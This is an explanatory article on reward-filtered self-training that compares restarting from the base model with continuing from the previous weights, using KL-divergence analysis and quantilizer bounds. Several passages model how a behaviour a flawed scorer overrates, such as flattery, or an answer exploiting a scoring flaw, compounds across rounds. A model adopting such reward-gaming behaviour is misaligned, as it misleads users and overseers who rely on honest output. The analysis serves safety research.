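# Restarting from the base model in each round of reward-filtered self-training

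## The training loop and the choice of starting weights

Reward-filtered self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model with its own output. The model answers a set of questions, an automatic check or a scoring model rates the answers, and the good ones become training data. The improved model then answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats for two to a few dozen rounds. These methods suit tasks where checking an answer is much easier than writing one, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming exercises with tests, because they need few or no worked solutions from people.

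Each round of training starts from some set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. STaR and ReST-EM, two of the best-known methods, start every round from the original pretrained model instead of taking the more obvious course of continuing from the last round's weights. The latest model still generates the training answers, so earlier rounds influence the new weights through the data.

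### One round and its terms

Given a prompt $x$, a language model builds an answer $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x).$$

The model, viewed as a distribution over answers, is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The base model is the pretrained model before any self-training. Its policy is $p_0$, and the policy after round $t$ is $p_t$.

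In each round, the sampling policy, which in these loops is the latest model, draws several answers to each prompt. Each answer gets a reward $r(x, y)$, which a filter turns into a weight $f(x, y)$. A binary filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0, while a graded filter gives better answers more weight. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the answers that passed the filter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a single pass of this kind as rejection sampling, in which the starting checkpoint generates answers, a reward model ranks them, and the starting checkpoint is fine-tuned on the best. A single pass involves no choice of starting weights because the latest model is the base model.

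Let $D_t$ be the answers from $p_t$ that pass the filter. A restart and a continuation both train on $D_t$, but from the second round on they start from different weights. A restart fine-tunes the base model, and a continuation fine-tunes $p_t$.

To say how far a policy has moved, researchers mostly use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)},$$

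which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $p$ puts its probability where $q$ has little. Suppose the base model solves a problem a quarter of the time, and a new policy solves it every time, with the various correct answers in the same proportions as before. The divergence of the new policy from the base is then $\log 4$, about 1.39. In the other direction it is infinite, because the new policy gives no probability to wrong answers that the base model still produces.

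All of the distance in that example is selection, the change that the filter is meant to produce. Real fine-tuning adds fitting error, which is any further change, whether from a finite set of samples, overfitting or side effects on other tasks. Drift is the total distance from the base model, including both selection and fitting error. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a work on choosing data for fine-tuning, measures drift outside the target task in three ways: as a prediction computed from the change in the weights, as the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on held-out reference text, and as the change in accuracy on reference benchmarks. The distinction between drift on the target task and drift outside it also matters for self-training, because a model can change a lot on the task it practises and hardly at all on a held-out task, one on which the loop neither samples nor trains.

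### ReST-EM step by step

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH training set and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS. In the Generate step, the current policy wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming task. The reward was binary, based on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for programming tasks, whether the program passed its tests.

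The training set included at most ten correct solutions per problem. This cap reduces the weight of easy problems relative to hard ones. If the policy solves one problem in 30 of 32 attempts and another in 2 of 32, the easier problem contributes five times as many examples as the harder one, instead of fifteen times as many without the cap. If the ten solutions are chosen at random, the mix of correct solutions within each problem stays the same, apart from sampling noise.

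The Improve step then maximises the reward-weighted log-likelihood

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\, r(x, y) \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of sampled solutions and $\theta$ stands for the weights. With rewards of 0 and 1 this amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions. Training goes on as long as the reward on a separate validation set keeps improving. It therefore ends when the extra practice stops paying off on new problems, which need not be the point at which the model reproduces the distribution of its training answers.

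The "EM" in the name is expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for problems with an unobserved quantity. Singh and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable $O$, where $O = 1$ marks a good answer, and make its probability proportional to the filter weight $f(x, y)$. The aim is to maximise $\log p_\theta(O = 1 \mid x)$, the log-probability that the policy produces something good. Computing this exactly would take a sum over every possible answer, so they work with a lower bound that holds for any auxiliary distribution $q$ over answers:

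$$L(p_\theta, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p(O = 1 \mid x, y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The E-step keeps the policy at $p_t$ and finds the best $q$, which is

$$q_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{f(x, y)\, p_t(y \mid x)}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \sum_y f(x, y)\, p_t(y \mid x).$$

For a binary filter, $q_{t+1}$ is the current policy $p_t$ with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one; $Z_t(x)$ is the probability that $p_t$ solves the problem. The Generate step draws from exactly this distribution by sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers. The M-step holds $q_{t+1}$ fixed and chooses the weights that minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q_{t+1} \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which means giving the filtered answers as much log-probability as possible. This is the same as the Improve step, apart from how much weight each problem gets.

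The base model appears in neither step. The KL term in the bound measures the distance from $q$ to the policy in training, not to $p_0$, and the M-step requires the best weights but does not specify where optimization should start. The restart is therefore an addition to the EM scheme, and it slightly weakens the usual guarantee. EM ensures that the bound never falls from one round to the next, provided the M-step fits $q_{t+1}$ at least as well as $p_t$ already did. Training that continues from $p_t$ meets this condition with any improvement in fit, but training that restarts from $p_0$ must first recover the fit $p_t$ had reached.

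The ReST-EM pseudocode has no line that resets the weights, so a programmer who followed it literally would start each round of training from the previous round's weights. The accompanying text specifies that every Improve step fine-tunes the base pretrained model.

### Which weights sample and which weights train

In reward-filtered self-training, the choice of which model generates solutions is separate from the choice of which weights to train. ReST-EM samples from the latest policy but fine-tunes from the base model's weights in each round. If it also sampled from the base model every time, extra rounds would only add more samples of the same kind. Singh and colleagues tested this on MATH with PaLM 2-L, the largest model they used. They drew three times the usual number of solutions from the base model and fine-tuned it once, which gave 40.3% accuracy on the test problems. The regular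 loop reached 41% in its second round and 41.9% in its third. All of these runs started from the same weights, so the later rounds' advantage came from the policy that generated the solutions. The margin is small, though, and Singh and colleagues say of another test in the same paper that repeat runs to measure the noise would have cost too much.

Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, take STaR and ReST-EM as proof that selected data can carry information between rounds without the previous round's weights. Their own loop works the same way. A coding model learns to clean up disposable files without damaging protected ones. Each round trains a fresh LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen network, using up to three recent collections of successful attempts plus 500 fixed rehearsal examples. They point out that behaviour from older rounds can persist after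 those rounds' examples leave the training data, if later agents reproduce it in their own successful attempts.

### What STaR and ReST did, and why

Restarting from the base model goes back to *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and questions with known answers but no written reasoning. Its Algorithm 1 copies the original model $M$ to $M_0$. In round $n$, model $M_{n-1}$ writes a rationale and an answer for every question, with a few worked examples in its prompt. Where the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint, and the hint is left out of the training data. The rationales that led to correct answers form the new dataset. The last line of the loop trains the original $M$, rather than $M_{n-1}$, on this dataset to produce $M_n$.

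Each round started again from $M$, but later rounds trained for longer and could move the weights further from it. The first round took 40 training steps, and each later round took 20% more than the one before. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Zelikman and colleagues had to stop increasing the number of steps at the thirtieth round, when it had reached 7,912. The only reason they give for returning to the original model is "to avoid overfitting".

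To limit overfitting, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) also made a deliberate choice of starting weights, but in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* they fine-tune each new policy from the previous one instead of restarting from the base model. ReST, which they tested on machine translation, alternates a Grow step, in which the current policy writes translations, with several Improve steps on the same batch. Each Improve step raises the reward threshold, leaving fewer but better translations to train on. Because language models quickly overfit small datasets, they also lower the learning rate at each step. A model that is already near the target needs only a small correction from the shrinking dataset. To keep the policies from diverging, they include the original human translations in the training mixture.

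ReST-EM drops the human data and the rising thresholds, and it restarts from the base model instead of continuing from the latest weights. The thresholds are unnecessary because, with rewards of only 0 and 1, every threshold in between selects the same answers. Singh and colleagues give a fuller reason for restarting than the one given for STaR. To limit task-specific overfitting, they "minimize drift from the base model" by always fine-tuning that model. They explain that a policy that diverges far from the pretrained model may do well on the target task but lose its ability to generalise to others. In support, they report that ReST-EM matches a continuation on the trained task and transfers better to held-out tasks.

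This differs from overfitting in the everyday sense of memorising the training problems, which the restart did not prevent. On APPS, test performance fell in the second round even though training had restarted from the base model, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small set of problems. It is unclear from Zelikman and colleagues' three words which of the two kinds they meant.

### A divided practice

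Neither choice has become standard. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, call the restart "resetting" and the continuation "accumulating". They classify STaR, ReST-EM and V-STaR, which trains an additional model to judge answers, as resetting, and Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, B-STaR and Lean-STaR as accumulating. They report that most works that build on STaR accumulate, and they do the same because it gave them better accuracy.

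A method described as "STaR-like" may not restart from the base model. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for its loop for shortening formal proofs, but each round fine-tunes the model produced by the previous round. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) also carries all weights over from round to round, though it is less similar to STaR because its model makes up its own problems and learns from a slowly changing average of itself. *SE-ADD* (2026), a system for detecting faked audio, keeps updating one adapter through all its rounds. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) also carries its weights over, but uses the initial model as the filter in every round.

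Restarts also remain in use, and papers now give more reasons for them. Some restarts use a growing dataset. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) retrained their models from scratch on the output of all earlier rounds. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) favours starting from a new base model in each iteration, on the grounds that old training patterns would otherwise constrain the search for new lines of reasoning. The developers of *ABot-ER* (2026), a reasoning model for robots, went back to the pretrained model when the format or rules of the data had changed, because habits from the old format interfered. When they had only reweighted the data, they continued from an earlier checkpoint.

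### Two readings of the restart

Singh and colleagues' phrase about minimising drift can refer to the starting weights or to the training target. A restart resets the starting weights, but the model is then trained towards the filtered distribution of the latest policy, and this distribution can move further from $p_0$ with every round.

Restarting may keep the policy near the base distribution. Each round would then have to cover the whole distance from $p_0$ to the target again, and a short round of fine-tuning would get only part of the way. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that its small models shifted towards one dominant answer format more slowly under a restart loop than under reinforcement learning, and conjectures that the cause is repeated fine-tuning from a fixed base.

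Alternatively, the restart may remove only fitting error. The effects of selection in earlier rounds would return in full through the samples, and discarding the weights would remove only the overfitting and side effects that had built up in them. One observation from STaR suggests this. Later rationales grew less like the original worked examples, even though every round began from the same pretrained weights. Zelikman and colleagues found that keeping the worked examples in the prompt during sampling limited this drift. Ng and Dodgson do not rely on the restart to keep the model close to the base. Two of the four training objectives they compare add an explicit penalty on the KL divergence from the base model.

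The two readings imply different results on the trained task. If restarting from the base model holds the policy back, selection on that task should progress more slowly than it would when continuing from the previous round's weights, or stop short. If restarting only removes fitting error, selection should get equally far, and the benefit should appear mainly on held-out tasks.

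## With an exact fit, the starting weights make no difference on the trained task

Fine-tuning moves a model towards its training data. If it runs until the fit is exact, the model ends with the same output distribution on the trained task, whatever weights it started from. This is an objection to the idea that a restart keeps the model near $p_0$.

The M-step minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q_{t+1} \,\|\, p)$, where $q_{t+1} \propto p_t f$ is the filtered distribution of the latest policy. In code, this is the usual fine-tuning loss, the average negative log-probability of the training answers, which splits into two parts:

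$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data, and the divergence is zero only when $p = q$. Neither part contains the weights at which training began, so an exact fit gives $p_{t+1} = q_{t+1}$ from any start. The first round is the same for a restart and a continuation. Both therefore enter the second round with the same policy, which gives them the same target, and they leave it with the same policy again. After $t$ rounds, both have reached

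$$p_t(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, f(x, y)^t.$$

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved the matching result in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* for an older reinforcement learning method, which repeatedly refits a policy to its own actions, weighting each by the return it earned. The new probability of an action is its old probability times its expected return, divided by the average return in that situation. If the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer, this is one round of the loop above with $f = r$. They also showed that repeating the update leads to an optimal policy. Their theorem allows the new policy to be any probability distribution, not only one that a given neural network can represent.

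### The four premises

The argument assumes that the network can represent the target, samples are unlimited, training reaches the optimum, and only the training prompts count. No real loop meets all four conditions, but an unmet condition does not always make the starting weights matter.

Limits on what the model can represent cause the least trouble. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so it can approach but never equal a target that gives wrong answers none. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that training can still aim at such a target, because $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which fine-tuning minimises, stays finite and only the reverse divergence is infinite. A network may also be unable to fit all prompts at once, and Štrupl and colleagues note that the loss counts errors more heavily in situations with high returns. In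 a loop with a binary filter and no cap on solutions per problem, those are the problems the model already solves most often. When the network can't fit every prompt, the formula $p_0 f^t$ no longer holds, but a restart and a continuation still have the same target, so they end with the same policy if that target has a single best approximation and both runs find it.

With finite samples, the training target is the sample itself. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 1%, and the loop draws 32 answers per problem, as ReST-EM does for mathematics. The chance of never drawing that answer is $0.99^{32}$, or 72%. If it is never drawn, a model that reproduced the sample exactly would stop giving it. Restarting would not prevent this, even though the base model could produce the answer, because an exact fit overwrites whatever the base weights contained about that prompt.

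The assumption that training reaches the optimum does not hold here, because both methods stop training early by design. ReST-EM ends each round when the validation reward stops improving, and STaR trains for a set number of steps. A run that stops early ends somewhere between its start and its target, so the starting weights matter, and restarting from the base model can weaken the effect of selection.

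The loss does not constrain the model on prompts outside the training set. In the proof by Štrupl and colleagues, the policy in situations that never occur "can be defined arbitrarily". A large network has many weight settings that fit the same training data but produce different behavior on other prompts, and the starting weights can determine which one training reaches.

Some evidence suggests that this freedom is narrower than it sounds. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on a new task and measured how much they forgot of other tasks. In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence from the base model on the new task explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for various measures of how far the weights had moved. Shenfeld and colleagues also used the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning as data for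 supervised fine-tuning, which resembles a single restart. The resulting model had the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting as the model that supplied the data. If forgetting depended only on the policy on the trained task, an exactly fitted restart would protect other tasks no better than a continuation. In their language-model experiments, however, the divergence explained only 71% of the variance. They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates, but it could also include real differences between models that agree on the trained task.

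### A behaviour with twice the filter weight

When the fit is exact, the effect of selection compounds across rounds even though each round restarts from the base model. Suppose the base model shows behaviour A in 1% of its answers, and the filter gives those answers twice the weight of all others. A could be a useful proof technique, or a habit such as flattery that a reward model overrates. Each round doubles the odds of A, from 1/99 at the start to $2^t/99$ after $t$ rounds, so the probability of A is then $2^t/(2^t + 99)$.

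| Exact rounds | Probability of A | $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.004 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.58 |
| 7 | 56% | 1.92 |
| 10 | 91% | 3.90 |

These numbers are the same for a restart and a continuation. In the tenth round, a restart takes a base model that shows A in 1% of its answers and trains it on data in which 91% of the answers show A. The divergence hardly changes at first and then grows quickly, towards a limit of $\log 100$, about 4.61, when every answer shows A. Someone who checked the policy after one or two rounds would find almost no drift, although the odds of A double in every round.

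The base model does not disappear from the formula. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which people choose favourites among $K$ generated samples and the next model trains on their choices. When $K$ is large, each exact round multiplies a sample's probability by $e^{r}$, before rescaling. (For behaviour A, this means a reward $\log 2$ higher than that of other answers.) They show that $t$ rounds lead to the same distribution as reinforcement learning that maximises

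$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \beta = 1/t.$$

The loop therefore behaves as if it had a penalty for moving away from the base model, but the penalty weakens with every round. After ten rounds, $\beta$ is down to 0.1. Restarting the weights does not change how many rounds of selection the data has been through, so it does not change $\beta$.

Unlike restarting from the base model, putting reference data into every round limits the divergence even with an exact fit, because it changes the target. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with a fixed share of such data, the divergence stays bounded however long the loop runs. In the example, if half of each round's training data came from the base model, A would level off at about 7.3% instead of rising towards 100%.

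A loop without a filter is a simple test of the argument, because every answer has the same weight and rounds with an exact fit should leave the policy unchanged. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a trait by fine-tuning it on a small seed dataset. Each model then wrote the training data for the next. In their supervised experiments, every cycle started again from the initial model, which had not been trained on the seed data. If restarting pulled the policy back towards that model, the trait should have faded.

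A mystical, effusive tone that Roe and colleagues call "bliss" kept roughly the same strength when each cycle trained on 250 or 1,000 generated answers, and with a large enough seed dataset it lasted for at least 20 cycles. Results with little data were erratic. Another trait, superstitious optimism, grew stronger with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Training that stops short of its target could explain the decay but not the growth, so chance differences between such small datasets probably played a part.

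### With a binary filter, one exact round is enough

The compounding in the example depends on a graded filter. A binary filter takes only the values 0 and 1, which don't change when raised to a positive power, so $p_0 f^t$ is the same for every $t \geq 1$. The first exact round gives the base policy conditioned on success, and further rounds leave it unchanged.

Dymetman calls this distribution the filtered model and gives a toy case with five possible answers. Their base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. Filtering gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their relative odds, and gives the others zero. Dymetman proves that the filtered model is the closest always-correct policy to the base model in KL divergence, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove the same property for rejection sampling. The divergence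 is $\log(1/Z_0)$, where $Z_0$ is the base model's success rate, so here it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. When the fit is exact, the trained policy is as close to the base model as an always-correct policy can be, with or without a restart.

With $f = r$, an exact round raises the mean reward by the variance of the reward divided by its old mean. For a problem that the base model solves a quarter of the time, the new mean is $0.25 + 0.1875/0.25 = 1$. Every answer then earns the same reward, so the variance is zero and further exact rounds change nothing.

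Behaviour A would also stop spreading. If answers with A pass a fixed check twice as often as other answers, A rises from 1% to 2.0% in the first round and stays there, because every remaining answer passes. A can keep spreading if the check is inconsistent, as when a language model acts as judge and its verdict on the same answer varies between readings. If each answer with A is twice as likely to be accepted as other answers every time, the average weight is graded even though each verdict is yes or no, and A climbs to 91% in ten rounds, as before.

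### Why later rounds still help

Real loops with binary filters do improve after the first round. ReST-EM's second and third rounds beat a single round with three times as many samples by a point or two. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares one round of fine-tuning on correct answers with three rounds, each of which samples from the previous round's model. Three rounds scored 3.2 percentage points higher on test problems, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.2, but showed no real gain (0.3 points) on problems from outside the training distribution. The 3.2-point gain is modest, since evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

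The main reason is probably that the first round does not fit the correct samples exactly. Singh and colleagues report that performance on the training problems rose linearly with the number of rounds. With an exact fit, performance would have reached 100% in the first round on every problem with at least one correct sample.

Some problems also have no correct sample at first. If the base model solves a problem 2% of the time, 32 attempts have a 48% chance of including at least one correct solution. Without one, the problem adds nothing to the training data. Training on other problems may raise the success rate, because all problems share one set of weights and a method learned on one can carry over to another. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of at least one correct solution rises to 81%, and the next round can train on a problem that the last one missed. The exact-fit formula leaves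 this out because it treats each prompt separately. It also doesn't cover test problems, where researchers usually measure the gains.

Sampling settings can also keep the model in a binary loop changing from round to round. ReST-EM samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier than they are under the model's own probabilities. Suppose two correct solutions differ in one token, with odds of 2 to 1 under the base model. The odds in the first round's data are then $2^{1/0.7}$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. If each round's model fits its data exactly and is sampled at 0.7, the odds reach about 7.5 to 1 in the third round's data. This change comes from the temperature rather than the filter, and a restart does not undo it because the samples carry it from round to round.

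Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, asked whether such gains go beyond what the starting model could already do. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model saw two examples of a text transformation, such as turning a full name into an initial, and wrote a short program to perform it. An exact checker ran each program on further examples, and the programs that worked became training data. Strozzi tested the models on 200 easier and 200 harder tasks held out from training, and measured how often at least one of 8 attempts (pass@8) or 64 attempts (pass@64) succeeded.

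Over four independent training runs, the first round raised pass@8 by an average of 7.2 points on the easier tasks and 5.1 on the harder ones. The second round added only 1.9 and 2.8. With 64 attempts the starting generator did better than the trained one, on both sets of tasks and in all four runs. This table gives the results that Strozzi reports in full, for one run after two rounds:

| | Starting generator | After two rounds |
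|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, 8 attempts | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier tasks, 64 attempts | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks, 8 attempts | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder tasks, 64 attempts | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Strozzi concludes that self-training makes solutions the model can already find more common, but doesn't extend the range of solutions it can find. In Strozzi's terms, self-training amplifies but does not compound, where "compound" refers to gains that speed up from round to round or exceed what the starting model can do with many attempts. Behaviour A still compounds in the ordinary sense, because its odds double every round.

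It is not entirely clear whether this loop restarts. Strozzi trains LoRA adapters on top of one frozen network, each only on data from its own round. Strozzi's phrase "fixed base" suggests a restart, but the paper does not specify whether each adapter starts afresh or from the previous one. The "base" that wins at 64 attempts is the first generator, an adapter that already had some training on the task, rather than the original Qwen3 model.

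The shrinking gains are expected with a binary filter, which runs out of wrong answers to remove. An exact fit would not explain the loss at 64 attempts, because it would keep every correct solution and make each more likely. Strozzi attributes the loss to fine-tuning that concentrates probability on a few programs, which would be a fitting error. Such a loss is not inevitable, since Singh and colleagues found that their largest model beat its base at every number of attempts they tested. Strozzi's results come from two rounds with one small model in one small programming language, and they include no comparison between restarting and continuing.

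### Repeated quantilization

The exact-fit argument also affects a safety guarantee that depends on staying close to a base distribution. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The base distribution might describe what people usually do. This method is meant to keep very strange, high-scoring actions rare if they were rare to begin with.

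Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property formally. If $D$ is the base distribution and $Q_q$ the quantilizer's, then $Q_q(a) \leq D(a)/q$ for every action $a$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_q}[c(a)] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\, c(a) \leq \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[c(a)].$$

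A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution. The designer does not need to know what the cost is, so the bound is useful when the score leaves out something important.

Fine-tuning a model on the best fraction of its own answers approximates a quantilizer of its policy. Carey built quantilizers in a similar way, by training networks to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations in three simple control tasks and games. Carey notes that the guarantee can weaken in practice because the network is trained only on samples from the base distribution and because it only approximates the target quantilizer. The exact-fit argument assumes, among other things, that neither limitation applies.

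Suppose a self-training loop keeps the better half of its answers in every round, with the same scoring throughout. With an exact fit, the first round gives a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$, whose cost is at most twice the base cost. The second round keeps the better half of that half, or the top quarter of the base distribution. After $t$ rounds, only the top $q^t$ remains, and the bound is $1/q^t$ times the base cost. For ten rounds at $q = 0.5$, that factor is 1,024. A harmful answer with a base probability of 0.01% and the highest score would then make up about 10% of the model's output.

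The factors multiply because keeping "the better half" sets a higher standard whenever the answers improve. With a fixed pass mark, the same answers pass every time, so exact rounds after the first have no effect. Similarly, MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten moves separately at $q = 0.5$, a particular sequence of moves can become 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution.

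Restarting from the base model with an exact fit does not restore the one-round bound. In the tenth round, the samples come from the top 1/512 of the base model's original distribution. The loop keeps the better half, and training the base model until it reproduces these answers makes it a quantilizer with $q = 1/1{,}024$. The factor would stay at two only if the loop sampled from the base model in every round, but then the later rounds would add no further selection.

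## With an incomplete fit, the restart limits how far selection can go

STaR and ReST-EM both stop training before the fit is exact. With a restart, every round starts from the base model, so unfinished training leaves the policy closer to $p_0$ than the target is. The size of this gap depends on the fitted fraction $\alpha$, the share of the distance to the filtered distribution that one round covers.

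### The exponent levels off

A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and its log-probabilities follow from these scores. Small changes in the weights change the scores roughly in proportion. As a first idealisation, suppose that one round of training moves every log-probability a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its target:

$$\log p_{t+1} = (1-\alpha) \log p_{\text{start}} + \alpha \log q_{t+1} + \text{constant}.$$

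Here $p_{\text{start}}$ is the policy when training begins, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one.

A continuation starts from $p_t$. Because $q_{t+1} \propto p_t f$, each round adds $\alpha \log f$ to the log-probabilities, so that

$$p_t \propto p_0 f^{\alpha t}.$$

This exponent has no upper limit, so incomplete training only slows selection. At $\alpha = 0.5$, two rounds produce as much selection as one exact round.

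A restart starts from $p_0$. Write its policy as $p_t \propto p_0 f^{s_t}$, where $s_t$ counts how many exact rounds of selection the policy contains. The next target has the exponent $s_t + 1$, the base model has the exponent 0, and training covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance between them. Therefore

$$s_{t+1} = \alpha(1 + s_t), \qquad s_t = \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^t \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

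Each restart loses some of the selection in its target, and the loss grows with the distance from the base model. At the limit, a round loses exactly as much as the filter adds. For behaviour A, which starts at 1% and has twice the filter weight of other answers, the two designs compare as follows:

| $\alpha$ | Limiting exponent, restart | A after 3 rounds, restart / continuation | A after 10 rounds, restart / continuation | Limit of A, restart |
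|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8% / 2.8% | 2.0% / 24% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.8% / 5.1% | 11% / 72% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.2% / 6.2% | 37% / 84% | 84% |

A continuation reaches the restart's limiting exponent after $1/(1-\alpha)$ rounds, which is two rounds at $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten at $\alpha = 0.9$. When training is thorough, the two designs differ little in shorter loops. After three rounds at $\alpha = 0.9$, the exponents are 2.44 for a restart and 2.7 for a continuation. ReST-EM ran for about three rounds, so the two designs' similar results on the trained task could mean either that the restart does not limit selection at all or that it does but the loop ended too early to show it.

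The limit has a second description. The policy $p_0 f^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log f(x,y)\right] - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0).$$

A restart with incomplete training therefore ends at the same point as reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty. With an exact fit, the implied penalty weight after $t$ rounds was $1/t$, which falls towards zero. With incomplete training it also falls, but never below $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.25 at 0.8 and 0.11 at 0.9. This lower limit is the strongest argument for the claim that restarting minimises drift, but a weight of 0.11 is a weak constraint that lets A reach a divergence of 3.42 from the base model, out of a possible 4.61.

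Sampling at a low temperature weakens the anchor further. At temperature $T$, the samples have the policy's log-odds divided by $T$. Take again two correct solutions with odds of 2 to 1 under the base model. The filter treats them alike, so their log-odds $L$ follow

$$L_{t+1} = (1-\alpha) L_0 + \frac{\alpha}{T} L_t.$$

The odds level off only if $\alpha < T$. At ReST-EM's temperature of 0.7, they level off at about 3.4 to 1 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and at 7 to 1 for $\alpha = 0.6$. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 or higher, they grow without limit, even though every round restarts from the base model.

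### Averaging probabilities instead

The first idealisation breaks down for a binary filter. The target gives wrong answers a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and any positive fraction of minus infinity is still minus infinity. Even at $\alpha = 0.01$, a single round would remove every wrong answer, which no real fine-tuning does. A second idealisation averages the probabilities themselves:

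$$p_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\, p_0 + \alpha\, q_{t+1}.$$

The model then behaves as if it answered from the filtered distribution with probability $\alpha$ and from the base model otherwise.

In this version, every answer keeps at least $1-\alpha$ times its base probability, regardless of the filter or the number of rounds. $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_t)$ is therefore at most $\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$, or 1.61 at $\alpha = 0.8$. The lower bound also protects correct answers that sampling misses. At $\alpha = 0.8$, a solution with a base probability of 1% stays at 0.2% or more.

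There is no matching ceiling on behaviours that the filter favours. Let $a_t$ be the probability of a rare behaviour and $w$ its filter weight relative to other answers. While it stays rare, filtering multiplies its probability by about $w$, and the policy takes over a fraction $\alpha$ of the result:

$$a_{t+1} \approx (1-\alpha)\, a_0 + \alpha w\, a_t.$$

If $\alpha w < 1$, the behaviour levels off at about $\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha w}$ times its base probability. If $\alpha w > 1$, it spreads until it is no longer rare. For behaviour A, with $w = 2$, the threshold is $\alpha = 0.5$. Without the approximation, the recursion gives a final level for A of 2.7% at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 61% at $\alpha = 0.8$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the level is 7.3%, the same as with an exact fit and half the training data from the base model, because both cases follow the same equation.

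A behaviour with ten times the filter weight of other answers needs only $\alpha > 0.1$ to spread. The restart can hold back habits that the filter slightly prefers, but it does little against an answer that exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets far more weight than the rest. The share at which a behaviour stops spreading is less certain. At $\alpha = 0.8$, A stops at 14% under the first idealisation and 61% under the second, and a real network probably follows neither.

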